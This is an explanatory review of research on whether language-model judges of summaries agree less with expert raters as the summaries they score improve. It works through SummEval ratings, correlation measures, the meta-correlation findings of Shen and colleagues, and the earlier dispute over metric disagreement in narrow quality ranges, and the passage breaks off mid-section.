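# Do language-model judges become less reliable as the summaries they score get better?

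## How a judge of summaries is tested against people

Automatic summarization uses a computer to produce a short text that carries the main content of a longer one. For a long time researchers checked the results either by asking people to rate them, which is slow and expensive, or by using a formula to compare each summary with one a person had written. Since about 2023 many have used a large language model instead. The model receives the article, the summary and instructions, and returns a score or a preference. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and a model in this role is known as a judge. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, estimated that a model takes about two minutes to evaluate a hundred summaries,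 while a person takes ten hours.

An automatic score is useful only if it matches how people rate the summary. To test this, researchers collect summaries from several systems (models that write summaries), have both people and the judge score them, and compute how closely the two sets of scores correlate. The match matters because the scores are used for more than ranking systems. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) lists other uses: filtering training data, picking the best of several candidate summaries, and rewarding a system during training.

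### What makes a summary good

An extractive system copies whole sentences or phrases from the article. An abstractive system writes its own, so it can merge sentences, paraphrase, and choose what to lead with. Suppose an article reports that a town council voted seven to two to close the public swimming pool until May because inspectors had found rust in the roof. One summary might read "The council has shut the pool until May over a rusting roof," and another "Swimmers must wait until spring after inspectors found corrosion above the water and councillors voted for closure." The two share hardly any words, and neither is clearly the right one. Shen and colleagues write that there are "countless equally good summaries" in abstractive summarization.

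Since no single model answer exists, raters score qualities instead. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, used four, usually called dimensions.

Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another. A summary that opens with "However, he refused to do so a second time" lacks coherence because readers can't tell who refused what. Consistency is factual agreement with the article. "The council voted to demolish the pool" is inconsistent, even though it reads well. Fluency is the grammar and formatting of each sentence. "Council the vote close pool until until May" is not fluent, even though a patient reader could work out the facts. Relevance is the choice of content. "The meeting began at seven o'clock" may be true and grammatical, but it takes up space that should have been used to mention the rusty roof.

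Real summaries often fail on one dimension and pass on another. Two systems in SummEval summarised a story about a royal guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace. One wrote that the incident was "caught on camera camera camera", and expert raters gave that summary 5.0 out of 5 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The other wrote that it was "caught on a manhole cover", and got 2.0 for consistency and 4.7 for fluency. Dai and colleagues found that the definitions of these dimensions can also vary slightly between studies. For example, one definition of factual consistency excludes personal and social statements from the check. Such differences can change the verdict on the same summary.

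### Scores, choices and older metrics

Judges commonly evaluate summaries in one of two ways. In the first, the judge sees one summary and scores it, usually from 1 to 5. Shen and colleagues wrote a prompt for this that names and defines the dimension to be scored, supplies the article and the summary, and asks for a one-sentence reason followed by a score. They also tried a multiple-choice version that gives each score a fixed description, such as "The majority of the Summary is relevant to the Article" for a four. In the second, the judge sees two summaries of the same article and picks the better one or calls them equal.

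Zheng and colleagues warn that a judge scoring one text at a time may miss subtle differences between two texts. Comparison puts the two side by side, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Shen and colleagues needed 1,200 calls to the judge to score the output of 12 systems on 100 articles. Comparing every pair of systems would have taken 13,200, so they compared only 11 closely matched pairs. Half of those 13,200 calls would have repeated a comparison with the texts in reverse order, because judges tend to favour whichever text comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar chatbot answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They suggest asking in both orders and counting a win only if the verdicts agree.

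The formats can also be combined. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, had a model write five summaries of an article, ranging from the worst possible to the best possible, and compared each real summary with those five. The comparisons add up to a score. With small open models, these scores matched human ratings about as well as the leading comparison methods did.

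Language-model judges replaced, or at least joined, older scorers called metrics. Three metrics come up repeatedly in the research. ROUGE (Lin, 2004) counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one or more reference summaries written by people. BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) matches words by similarity of meaning in context instead of by spelling, so "consumers prefer imported cars" can get credit against the reference "people like foreign cars". BARTScore (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) uses a text-generating model called BART to compute how probable the summary is given the article or a reference, on the assumption that the model is more likely to generate a good summary.

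### The SummEval ratings

Much of the evidence on judges of summaries rests on one collection of human ratings, SummEval. Fabbri and colleagues drew 100 news articles at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories, and gathered the summaries that 16 systems had written of each, 1,600 in all. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on all four dimensions. Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarization and the third a senior thesis. After a first round, the experts reviewed the cases where one expert's score differed widely from the others', and they could see each other's scores while doing so. Later studies generally use the average of the three experts' scores as the human standard. The crowdworkers' ratings showed almost no correlation with that average.

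Of the 16 systems, 4 are extractive and 12 are abstractive, and studies of judges often use only the abstractive ones. The abstractive systems' average scores range from 2.28 to 4.18 for coherence and from 3.27 to 4.96 for consistency. The reference summaries that came with the articles scored lower than the best systems, with 3.26 for coherence and 4.47 for consistency, partly because many of them are bullet points run together and some contain advertisements for other stories. A metric that rewards resemblance to these references is therefore using a rather poor standard.

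Fabbri and colleagues give release dates of 2017 to 2019 for the systems in SummEval, so all of them predate the chat models that were later used to judge their summaries. A result on SummEval therefore shows how a judge scores summaries from that period, and it may not carry over to the summaries that models write now.

### Turning two columns of numbers into one

Once each summary has a human rating and a judge's score, a correlation coefficient measures how closely the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one set falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the two rise together exactly). In research on judges, "agreement" usually means such a correlation. Researchers commonly use three coefficients.

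Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For human ratings x and judge's scores y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ both depend only on the order of the scores. Spearman's ρ replaces each score with its rank and, if there are no ties, equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a summary's two ranks and n is the number of summaries. Kendall's τ is based on how often people and the judge rank the same summary higher when the summaries are compared in pairs.

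Kendall's τ is the easiest to calculate by hand. Suppose five summaries have average human ratings of 2, 3, 3.67, 4.33 and 5, and the judge gives them 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The judge orders eight of the ten pairs as people do and reverses two, the first and second summaries and the third and fourth. So τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. On the same numbers, Spearman's ρ is 0.8 and Pearson's r is 0.77, so a τ of 0.6 in one paper and a ρ of 0.8 in another may describe equally good judges.

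Ties are frequent because a judge answering in whole numbers has only five scores to give, and the average of three experts can take only 13 values, as Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. The usual version of Kendall's coefficient, τ-b, leaves tied pairs out of the numerator and adjusts the denominator. If the judge in the example had given 4 to both the third and the fourth summary, it would have eight pairs right, one wrong and one tied, and τ-b would be (8 − 1) / √(10 × 9), or about 0.74, which is higher than if it had put those two summaries in the wrong order.

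None of the three coefficients measures how harsh a judge is. With the reason-then-score prompt, OpenAI's ChatGPT gave the 12 abstractive systems an average of 2.59 for fluency, while the experts' average was 4.61. A judge could score every summary lower than the experts did by that same amount and still have a correlation of 1 with them.

### Three levels of agreement

Agreement also depends on which summaries are included in the calculation together, and this choice can matter more than the choice of coefficient. Pooled agreement is calculated over every summary from every system together. Per-system agreement uses only one system's summaries, so it measures whether the judge can tell that system's better summaries from its worse ones. System-level agreement averages each system's scores over all the articles, then correlates the judge's averages with people's, so it measures whether the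 judge ranks the systems as people do.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Three systems each summarise three articles. Each cell shows the human rating before the slash and the judge's score after it.

| System | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 2.00 / 1.67 |
| B | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 3.00 / 3.33 |
| C | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 4.00 / 4.67 |

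The averages rise together, and the system-level Pearson correlation is 1.00 to two decimal places. Within each system, though, the judge can't tell better summaries from worse ones, and the per-system correlation is exactly 0 for all three. For example, it gives system A's summaries of articles 1 and 3 the same score, although people rated one of them 1 and the other 3. Pooling the nine summaries gives a correlation of 0.66, which comes entirely from differences between the systems but could be mistaken for moderate skill at telling individual summaries apart.

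Real judges show the same pattern in a milder form. On consistency, Shen and colleagues report a pooled Spearman correlation of 0.42 between ChatGPT and the experts. Within individual systems, the correlation ranges from −0.09 to 0.53. Their published system averages for the same judge and dimension give a system-level correlation of about 0.84. Gao and colleagues found similar gaps across 30 sets of ratings covering translation, dialogue and story writing as well as summaries. GPT-4 Turbo, scoring from 1 to 5, had average correlations of 0.92 at system level, 0.51 pooled and 0.31 within individual systems.

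The high system-level figures call for some caution because they are calculated from few points. With 12 systems, there are only 12 averages to correlate, and one or two very weak systems can account for much of the result. On SummEval, a per-system figure uses 100 summaries, and a pooled figure uses 1,200 or more.

Many papers prefer another grouping, which takes one article at a time, correlates the scores of the different systems' summaries of it, and averages the results over the articles. (In the invented table this gives 0.94.) Dai and colleagues call it summary-level, Lawrence and colleagues call it sample-level, and Gao and colleagues call it input level and complain that some studies never make clear which grouping they used. According to Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, people typically use metrics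 to support the claim either that one summary of an article is better than another or that one system is better than another. Correlating within each article suits the first claim, and the system-level figure is the natural test of the second. Per-system agreement matters for a different job, such as finding the articles on which a system did badly.

### The question

Shen and colleagues compared per-system agreement across the 12 abstractive systems and found that on several dimensions it was lower for the systems people rated higher. They express this relation as a single number, the meta-correlation. There are three views on whether it means that language-model judges become less reliable as summaries get better. The first is that they do, because judges cannot detect the differences that remain between good summaries. The second is that the drop comes from the way agreement is measured,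 since any correlation tends to shrink when the summaries compared are nearly equal in quality or nearly all at the top of the scale. The third is that the drop depends on how able the judge is, so a decline in the models of 2023 need not recur in stronger ones.

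## First view: judges become less reliable as summaries improve

The evidence for this view comes mainly from one study, which Shen and colleagues published in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. An earlier draft, *Are Large Language Models Good Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization?* (2023), tested only ChatGPT, using the gpt-3.5-turbo model. The final paper reworded the prompts and added two more judges, GPT-4 (OpenAI's strongest model at the time) and Llama 2 (an open model from Meta that comes in three sizes). All of these are 2023 models, far weaker than the best ones available now.

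Shen and colleagues accept that ChatGPT and GPT-4 score summaries better than the common older metrics do, but they argue that the scores "become more unreliable with higher-quality summaries". If so, judges are least reliable where researchers most need them, since people who build a new system usually want to compare it with the best existing ones.

### The design

The study used the 12 abstractive systems in SummEval. They all summarised the same articles, so easier articles can't explain why agreement differs from one system to another. ChatGPT ran at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, and each request started a new conversation.

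Shen and colleagues asked for a reason before the score because models often answer better after writing out their reasoning. But the reasons can be wrong, which may make the scores wrong too. The fixed descriptions in the multiple-choice format were meant to prevent this. The head-to-head format, which compares two summaries, lists "equally good" as an option because ChatGPT rarely called a tie when it could answer in its own words.

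To define each dimension in the prompts, the researchers kept the first sentence of the SummEval definition, asked the model to define the word, and added the phrases from the model's answer that fitted. They thought a judge might do better with a definition partly in its own words.

### How to calculate the meta-correlation

The meta-correlation takes three calculations.

Start with the quality of each system, Q. If h(i,j) is the experts' average rating of system i's summary of article j, and there are N articles, then

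Q(i) = (1/N) · Σ h(i,j), summing over the articles j.

Next comes per-system agreement, P. If m(i,j) is the judge's score for the same summary, then

P(i) = ρ( [m(i,1), …, m(i,N)], [h(i,1), …, h(i,N)] ),

where ρ is a correlation coefficient, here Spearman's. Each system now has two numbers, one for how good it is and one for how well the judge can sort its summaries. The meta-correlation, M, correlates the two across all k systems:

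M = ρ( [Q(1), …, Q(k)], [P(1), …, P(k)] ).

Shen and colleagues regard a value near 0 as ideal, because the judge then works equally well on good and bad systems. A negative value means that agreement is lower on better systems. The most extreme case in the study is GPT-4 scoring relevance. (BART, which also underlies the metric BARTScore, appears here as a system that writes summaries.)

| System | Average human rating for relevance (Q) | GPT-4's agreement with the experts (P) |
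|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | 4.26 | 0.005 |
| BART | 4.25 | 0.143 |
| T5 | 4.23 | 0.210 |
| Unified-ext-abs | 3.85 | 0.169 |
| ROUGESal | 3.83 | 0.237 |
| Closed book decoder | 3.67 | 0.307 |
| Multi-task | 3.63 | 0.277 |
| Pointer Generator | 3.55 | 0.425 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 3.52 | 0.413 |
| Bottom-Up | 3.38 | 0.510 |
| GPT-2 | 3.30 | 0.479 |
| Improve-abs | 3.15 | 0.500 |

Pegasus ranks first in the human column and last in the other column, a difference of 11 places. The squared differences for all 12 systems add up to 560, so M = 1 − (6 × 560) / (12 × 143), which is about −0.96.

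Spearman's ρ uses only rank order, so M would be just as low if agreement fell only from 0.51 to 0.50. The per-system figures show that the drop is large. GPT-4's agreement averages 0.47 over the five lowest-rated systems and 0.12 over the three highest-rated. For Pegasus, agreement is so close to zero that GPT-4's scores did not help identify that system's more relevant summaries.

A meta-correlation near 0 isn't always a good sign, since a judge that scored at random would also get one. For coherence, the smallest Llama 2 model had a pooled correlation with the experts of −0.001. Its meta-correlation of 0.24 on that dimension doesn't show that it was a steady judge, because there was almost no agreement that could fall as summaries improved.

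### The results

Across all 1,200 summaries pooled together, the judges did reasonably well for their time. In the draft, ChatGPT's multiple-choice scores had Spearman correlations with the experts' scores of 0.42 for coherence, 0.36 for consistency, 0.24 for fluency and 0.37 for relevance. The correlations for ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, were 0.19, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.32. BARTScore's were closer to ChatGPT's, at 0.38, 0.27, 0.17 and 0.38, and a version further trained on news data beat ChatGPT on all four dimensions. With the final paper's prompts, the OpenAI models had higher correlations than the metrics. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, had lower correlations than plain BARTScore on every dimension except consistency.

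The meta-correlations are less encouraging. An asterisk marks a value that would occur less than 5% of the time if quality and agreement were unrelated. With 12 systems, the cutoff is about ±0.58.

| Judge and prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, reason then score | −0.04 | −0.81* | −0.75* | −0.56 |
| GPT-4, reason then score | −0.53 | −0.60 | −0.84* | −0.96* |
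| ChatGPT, multiple choice | −0.17 | −0.80* | −0.62* | −0.36 |
| ChatGPT, reason then score, SummEval's full definitions | −0.56 | −0.75* | −0.83* | −0.38 |
| ChatGPT, multiple choice, SummEval's full definitions | −0.31 | −0.55 | −0.81* | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT, one to five stars | −0.08 | −0.66* | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.24 | −0.52 | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.29 | −0.58* | −0.45 | −0.05 |
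| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.42 | −0.81* | −0.32 | −0.24 |

The third row can be calculated from the correlations that Shen and colleagues publish for each system. Those correlations also give −0.77 instead of −0.81 for ChatGPT's consistency in the first row, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. GPT-4's −0.60 for consistency just misses significance because it is based on only 11 systems. Unified-ext-abs is left out because GPT-4 gave all its summaries full marks, and a correlation can't be calculated when every score is the same.

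The main result is in the first two rows, where all eight values are negative and four are significant. The comparison between the two judges is perhaps the best argument for the first view. On fluency, GPT-4 agreed with the experts more closely than ChatGPT did for all 12 systems, but its agreement still fell as the summaries improved, and its meta-correlation was slightly lower than ChatGPT's. On relevance, GPT-4 was better than ChatGPT on several of the weakest systems and worse on the two strongest. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.29 with ChatGPT to 0.48 with GPT-4 for GPT-2's summaries, but fell from 0.22 to almost zero for those of Pegasus.

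The decline varies by dimension, though. No judge produced a significant value for coherence with any prompt, and only GPT-4 produced one for relevance. ChatGPT's decline is firm only for consistency and fluency, the two dimensions on which the experts gave the best systems nearly full marks.

The coherence figures also vary a lot with the prompt's wording. ChatGPT's meta-correlation for coherence was −0.53 with the draft's prompt, −0.04 with the final paper's prompt, and −0.56 with the prompt that included SummEval's full definition. All three prompts ask for a reason and then a score. The coherence result therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a researcher who tried only one of these prompts could have concluded either that ChatGPT becomes less reliable as summaries improve or that it does not. The consistency figures are steadier, at −0.85 in the draft and −0.52 or lower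 for every judge and prompt in the table.

The nine rows of mostly negative numbers are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same 12 systems, 100 articles and three experts. If something peculiar to BART's or T5's summaries made them hard to score, it would affect every row.

### Close pairs

Researchers often need to know only which of two systems is better. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, and Shen and colleagues found that a judge's scores put an average of 58.5 of them, across the four dimensions, in the same order as the experts' ratings did. Among the 11 pairs of neighbours in the overall human ranking, such as BART (average rating 4.57 across the four dimensions) and Pegasus (4.55), the judge got 7 right, compared with the 5.5 expected from guessing.

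Showing ChatGPT the two summaries together in a head-to-head prompt didn't solve the problem. It picked the right system in 8 of the 11 pairs for coherence, 7 for consistency, 7 for fluency and 4 for relevance. The draft had reported 7, 9, 7 and 6 respectively, and described the method as especially effective for consistency. With so few pairs, a change in two verdicts can create or remove an apparent success like that.

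Small differences are hard to detect at any level of quality, and the 11 close pairs span the whole ranking, down to the two weakest systems. So the drop from 58.5 out of 66 to 7 out of 11 mainly reflects how close the pairs are. Still, the head-to-head verdicts give the first view some support. ChatGPT agreed with the experts in 5 of 12 verdicts on the three pairs at the top of the ranking (each pair was judged on four dimensions), and in 21 of 32 on the other eight pairs.

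In one of ChatGPT's failures near the top, the experts clearly preferred one system to the other. If a win on an article counts as one point and a tie as half, they preferred T5 to Unified-ext-abs on relevance by 72.5 points to 27.5, while ChatGPT rated the two almost equal, at 49.25 to 50.75. ChatGPT could be just as wrong about poor systems. The experts preferred GPT-2 to Bottom-Up on coherence by 76 to 24, but ChatGPT preferred Bottom-Up by 58.25 to 41.75.

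### Why agreement might fall

The simplest explanation is that judges can easily spot obvious faults, such as a word repeated three times or a quotation attributed to the wrong person. When a system rarely makes such mistakes, its summaries differ in subtler ways, such as whether they include the article's second most important fact, and the judge has to weigh these differences as an expert would.

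Shen and colleagues report that judges often took off marks for reasons unrelated to the dimension they were scoring. ChatGPT marked a summary down for consistency because it repeated a phrase. GPT-4 called another summary accurate but gave it 4 out of 5 for consistency, on the grounds that it could have mentioned that a footballer was unhappy in France. GPT-4 also gave a one-sentence summary 1 out of 5 for fluency, on the grounds that one sentence gave too little information about the article.

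Irrelevant reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain why ChatGPT is less reliable on better summaries, because it was more common where ChatGPT agreed more with the experts. When scoring consistency, ChatGPT gave irrelevant reasoning in 42% of its evaluations of Improve-abs, the weakest system, and in 10% of its evaluations of T5, one of the strongest. Its agreement with the experts was 0.40 on Improve-abs and −0.09 on T5.

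The two facts may still be compatible, because irrelevant reasoning could be more common in bad summaries but more damaging in good ones. Poor summaries tend to have several faults at once, so a judge that lowers a garbled summary's consistency score for repetition may still give roughly the score it deserves. A good summary may have no other fault, so a mark taken off for the wrong reason makes its score less accurate. This is a guess that was not tested in the study.

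GPT-4's weakness is instead that it scores too generously. For the four systems that experts rated highest for relevance, its average scores were all at least 4.95, while the experts' averages ranged from 3.85 to 4.26. A judge that gives almost every summary full marks can't rank them, even if it detects differences between them.

Some evidence on this question comes from the models' internal activity. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two newer open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the SummEval summaries and recorded their internal activity just before each score. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into separate features, to find features that were active more often on summaries the experts had rated well, or more often on those they had rated badly. In seven of eight combinations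 of judge and dimension, more features were associated with bad summaries than with good ones. For consistency, Gemma 3 had 66 features associated with bad summaries and 21 with good ones. The exception was Qwen 3.5 on coherence, with 36 for good summaries and 21 for bad.

If a judge mostly detects flaws, it would have less evidence to score by as flaws became rare, as the first view requires. But Haldar and colleagues counted a summary as good if its median expert rating was 4 or 5, so their features separate good from bad and don't show whether the judge can tell a 4 from a 5. Another of their results complicates the first view. They trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen of these features, and in most cases its predictions matched the experts better than the judge's own scores did. For coherence, agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.68 for Gemma 3, on a scale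 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The classifier had the advantage of training on expert ratings, and its training and test summaries came from the same systems, so it may partly have learned to recognise the systems. Even so, low agreement may mean that the judge detected a difference that its score didn't reflect, and a better way of extracting the score could then recover some of the apparent loss in reliability.

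### A proposed warning sign

Someone scoring a new system normally has no human ratings of it, and so can't calculate how well the judge agrees with people on that system. Shen and colleagues proposed instead correlating the judge's scores for the system's summaries under the reason-then-score prompt with its scores for the same summaries under the multiple-choice prompt. They suggested relying on the judge if the two sets of scores agree well, and asking people to rate the summaries otherwise.

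For consistency, the agreement between ChatGPT's two formats is a fairly good guide to how well its reason-then-score ratings agree with the experts. Across the 12 systems, the Spearman correlation between these two measures is about 0.69, based on the published figures. GPT-2 had the highest value on both, with correlations of 0.73 between formats and 0.53 with the experts. For T5, the correlation between formats was −0.02, which was a clear warning, and the correlation with the experts was −0.09.

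The method fails for relevance, as Shen and colleagues say. The same calculation gives only about 0.16. ChatGPT's two formats agreed with each other about equally well for every system, between 0.45 and 0.59, while agreement with the experts ranged from 0.20 to 0.52. For T5, the correlation between formats was 0.53, but agreement with the experts was only 0.20. Both sets of scores come from the same model, so if it misjudges which facts in an article matter, it will make the same mistake in both formats and the scores will still agree.

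There is also no general rule for how much agreement between formats is enough. The threshold may differ between datasets, and finding it requires the human ratings that the method was meant to avoid.

### What the study can't settle

A hundred summaries per system is a small sample. A correlation of 0.2 over 100 summaries is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.38, so the order of many of the per-system correlations could change if the study used different articles. Shen and colleagues suggest that agreement within systems might improve with more summaries. A larger sample would make each correlation more precise, but there is no particular reason to expect the correlations to rise. The researchers also warn that 12 systems may not be a fair sample, and that they made little effort to find the best prompt.

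Nobody can repeat the work exactly anymore, because OpenAI withdrew the version of gpt-3.5-turbo that the researchers began with before they finished the paper. The researchers released all the judges' responses, though. A new version of the test would be cheap, since scoring one system's 100 summaries with ChatGPT cost about two dollars.

Another problem is that the meta-correlation compares systems, but people usually draw conclusions from it about individual summaries. BART, Pegasus and T5 are the three highest-rated systems for coherence, fluency and relevance, with similar scores on all three. Much of the result therefore depends on how judges score these three systems' summaries, which may be hard to score because they are good or because of something else they share. The study can't separate these explanations, and it leaves open whether the decline would remain after correcting for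 tied scores and full marks.

Disagreement among the experts seems a weak explanation for the judges' lower reliability on better systems. No judge could have matched the experts' average if the experts had disagreed more about those systems, but the standard deviation of their consistency ratings was 0.34 for Improve-abs and 0.02 for BART, and for relevance it stayed between 0.49 and 0.54 for all 12 systems.

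### Later use of the finding

Other researchers have repeated the conclusion more often than they have tested it. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (2024) lists it among the known limits of judges. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) state the general idea more strongly, writing that current judges can tell good summaries from bad ones but can't tell which of the good ones is best. So instead of asking for scores, they had a model write yes-or-no questions about a summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the article, and count how often the answers matched. Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, likewise write that judges fall short of people, especially when the outputs are good. Neither paper tests that claim. The idea is older than language-model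 judges, and *References Matter* (2025) cites work from 2019 and 2021 that reported it for metrics.

Two papers from November 2026 scored the SummEval summaries again with newer models. Haldar and colleagues measured agreement over summaries from all the systems together, and so did Narayanan (2026) for the main results of *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, which used six sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Averaged over the four dimensions, Narayanan's pooled Pearson correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest. Pooled agreement doesn't show whether agreement still falls on the better systems. Narayanan also found that which system wrote a summary accounts for 40% of the variation in the largest model's scores, compared with 27% for the experts' ratings, so some of the improvement may come from telling systems apart.

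In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues follow up the close-pair result more directly. They argue that the usual tests overstate judges' reliability for model development, where researchers mostly compare versions that are close in ability. When they restricted the test to systems that perform similarly, every judge they tried had a low correlation with human judgments.

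## Second view: agreement falls in any narrow band of quality

On the second view, judges look less reliable on the best systems only because those systems' summaries are nearly equal in quality. On this view, the judges' errors are no larger than usual, and agreement would also fall among systems that are similarly bad. Researchers had the same argument about metrics such as ROUGE before language-model judges existed.

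### The dispute over older metrics

Researchers used to choose metrics by testing them on human ratings from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which ran shared tasks for summarization systems. Peyrard (2019) pointed out in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* that the ratings in use dated from 2008 and 2009, and that newer systems wrote better summaries than most of the ones that had been rated. Peyrard had no human ratings of better summaries, and so tested whether the metrics agreed with one another on them. If two metrics rank the same good summaries differently, at least one must differ from how people would rank them.

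To get summaries of every quality, Peyrard used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines selections of sentences and favours the ones that score best. For each of five metrics, it produced 400 summaries per topic, from random ones to the best it could find. Removing duplicates left about 1,763 summaries per topic. Peyrard then formed a top group from the roughly 102 summaries per topic that scored higher than LexRank, a common baseline system, on at least one metric.

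The metrics ROUGE-2 and JS-2 both compare the two-word sequences in a summary with those in the references, so they should agree. Their Kendall correlation was 0.89 on the summaries that people had rated, but only 0.28 on the top group. Six of the ten pairs of metrics had negative correlations in the top group. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that a summary shares with a reference, had negative correlations with all four other metrics.

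Peyrard anticipated the objection that narrow ranges lower correlations. The top group covered 38% of the full range of scores, about as much as the 35% covered by the summaries that people had rated, and it had more summaries per topic (102 against 50). This only partly answers the objection, because a range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, while a correlation also depends on how the scores are spread between them. If most of the top group scored just above LexRank and a few summaries scored far higher, the range would be wide even though most of the summaries were nearly equal.

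Bhandari, Gour and colleagues replied to Peyrard with a better-controlled test in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020). Peyrard had compared the full range of quality with its top part, which was narrower as well as better, so either difference could have lowered the correlations. Bhandari and colleagues randomly sampled 500 of Peyrard's summaries for each topic, averaged each summary's scores on six metrics, and divided the range of averages into three equal parts. They did the same with new summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The table gives some of the resulting Kendall correlations.

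| Metrics compared | Summaries | Whole range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and ROUGE-2 | TAC | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | TAC | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE-1 and JS-2 | TAC | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-1 and JS-2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

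Every pair of metrics agreed less within each third than over the whole range. On the TAC summaries, which Peyrard used, the bottom third had the lowest or equal lowest correlation for 14 of the 15 pairs, and the top third did not have the lowest for any. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that summaries from a narrow range are similar and so hard to rank, whether they are good or bad.

The CNN/DailyMail results fit this view less well. The top third had the lowest correlation for 8 of the 15 pairs, all involving either JS-2 or MoverScore, a metric that compares meanings much as BERTScore does. Some metrics may therefore have a real weakness on the best summaries. But even in one of the clearest cases, ROUGE-1 and JS-2, the bottom third shows most of the same drop in correlation as the top third, where it falls from 0.66 to 0.16.

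### The F/N ratio

Another of Peyrard's arguments uses a ratio called F/N. For a given summary, N is the number of other summaries that beat it on at least one metric, and F is the number that beat it on every metric. If the metrics agreed perfectly, F/N would be 1. Peyrard found that the ratio dropped quickly as the given summary got better, and concluded that the metrics no longer agreed on what counted as an improvement.

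Bhandari and colleagues repeated the calculation with random numbers between 0 and 1 in place of the metrics' scores, and the ratio dropped in the same way. Random numbers don't agree at any level of quality, so the drop can't show that metrics agree less on high-quality summaries.

Suppose there are five random "metrics", and the chosen summary beats 20% of the others on each. Another summary then has an 80% chance of beating it on any one metric and a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of beating it on all five. It is almost certain to win on at least one, so F/N is about 0.33. If the chosen summary beats half of the others on each metric, another summary has a 3% chance of winning on all five and a 97% chance of winning on at least one, so F/N is about 0.03. If the chosen summary beats 80% of the others on each metric, F/N is about 0.0005.

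Bhandari and colleagues also computed the ratio in the opposite direction, dividing the number of summaries that were worse than the chosen one on every metric by the number that were worse on at least one. This ratio rose with quality, both for real metrics and for random numbers. By Peyrard's reasoning, the rise would mean that metrics agree more among the best summaries.

### How choosing by score lowers correlations

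A narrow range doesn't explain all of Peyrard's results. The correlation between ROUGE-2 and JS-2 was 0.28 in Peyrard's top group but 0.61 in the top third, although both sets of summaries came from the same pool. Between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, it was −0.19 in the top group and 0.49 in the top third. Part of the difference may come from the averaging, since Bhandari and colleagues left out correlations that were not statistically significant, which tend to be the weakest. The rule for choosing the top group probably matters too.

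Under Peyrard's rule, a summary with a poor ROUGE-2 score could enter the top group only if it scored well on another metric. The rule removed summaries that scored low on every metric and kept those with conflicting scores. This lowers the correlations even if the metrics work as well on good summaries as on bad ones.

In a hypothetical case, two metrics each measure a summary's true quality with some random error, and their Pearson correlation is 0.80 over a large, normally distributed set of summaries. Selecting the best tenth by true quality lowers the correlation to 0.40. Selecting the best tenth by the average of the two metrics lowers it to 0.20, and selecting the tenth that pass a fixed mark on at least one metric lowers it to 0.10. So Peyrard's rule lowers correlations beyond the effect of a narrower range. Choosing by average score, as Bhandari and colleagues did, also lowers them,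 but by less, and the effect is smaller when the average includes six metrics.

The genetic algorithm probably made the effect stronger. Each run optimized a single metric, so the top group mixed summaries that suited ROUGE-L, summaries that suited ROUGE-2, and so on. This could help explain the negative correlations, because narrowing the range can reduce a correlation to zero but not below it if the metrics' errors are unrelated. Peyrard acknowledged that future systems might not produce the same mix of summaries as the algorithm.

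Shen and colleagues did not select summaries by score, so this problem doesn't affect their study. If the second view is right about their result, the cause must be the narrow range itself or the top of the rating scale.

### Why a narrow range lowers agreement

A simple model shows how agreement can fall while the judge stays the same. Suppose each summary has a true quality T. The human rating and the judge's score each equal T plus an error, and the two errors are independent of each other and of T.

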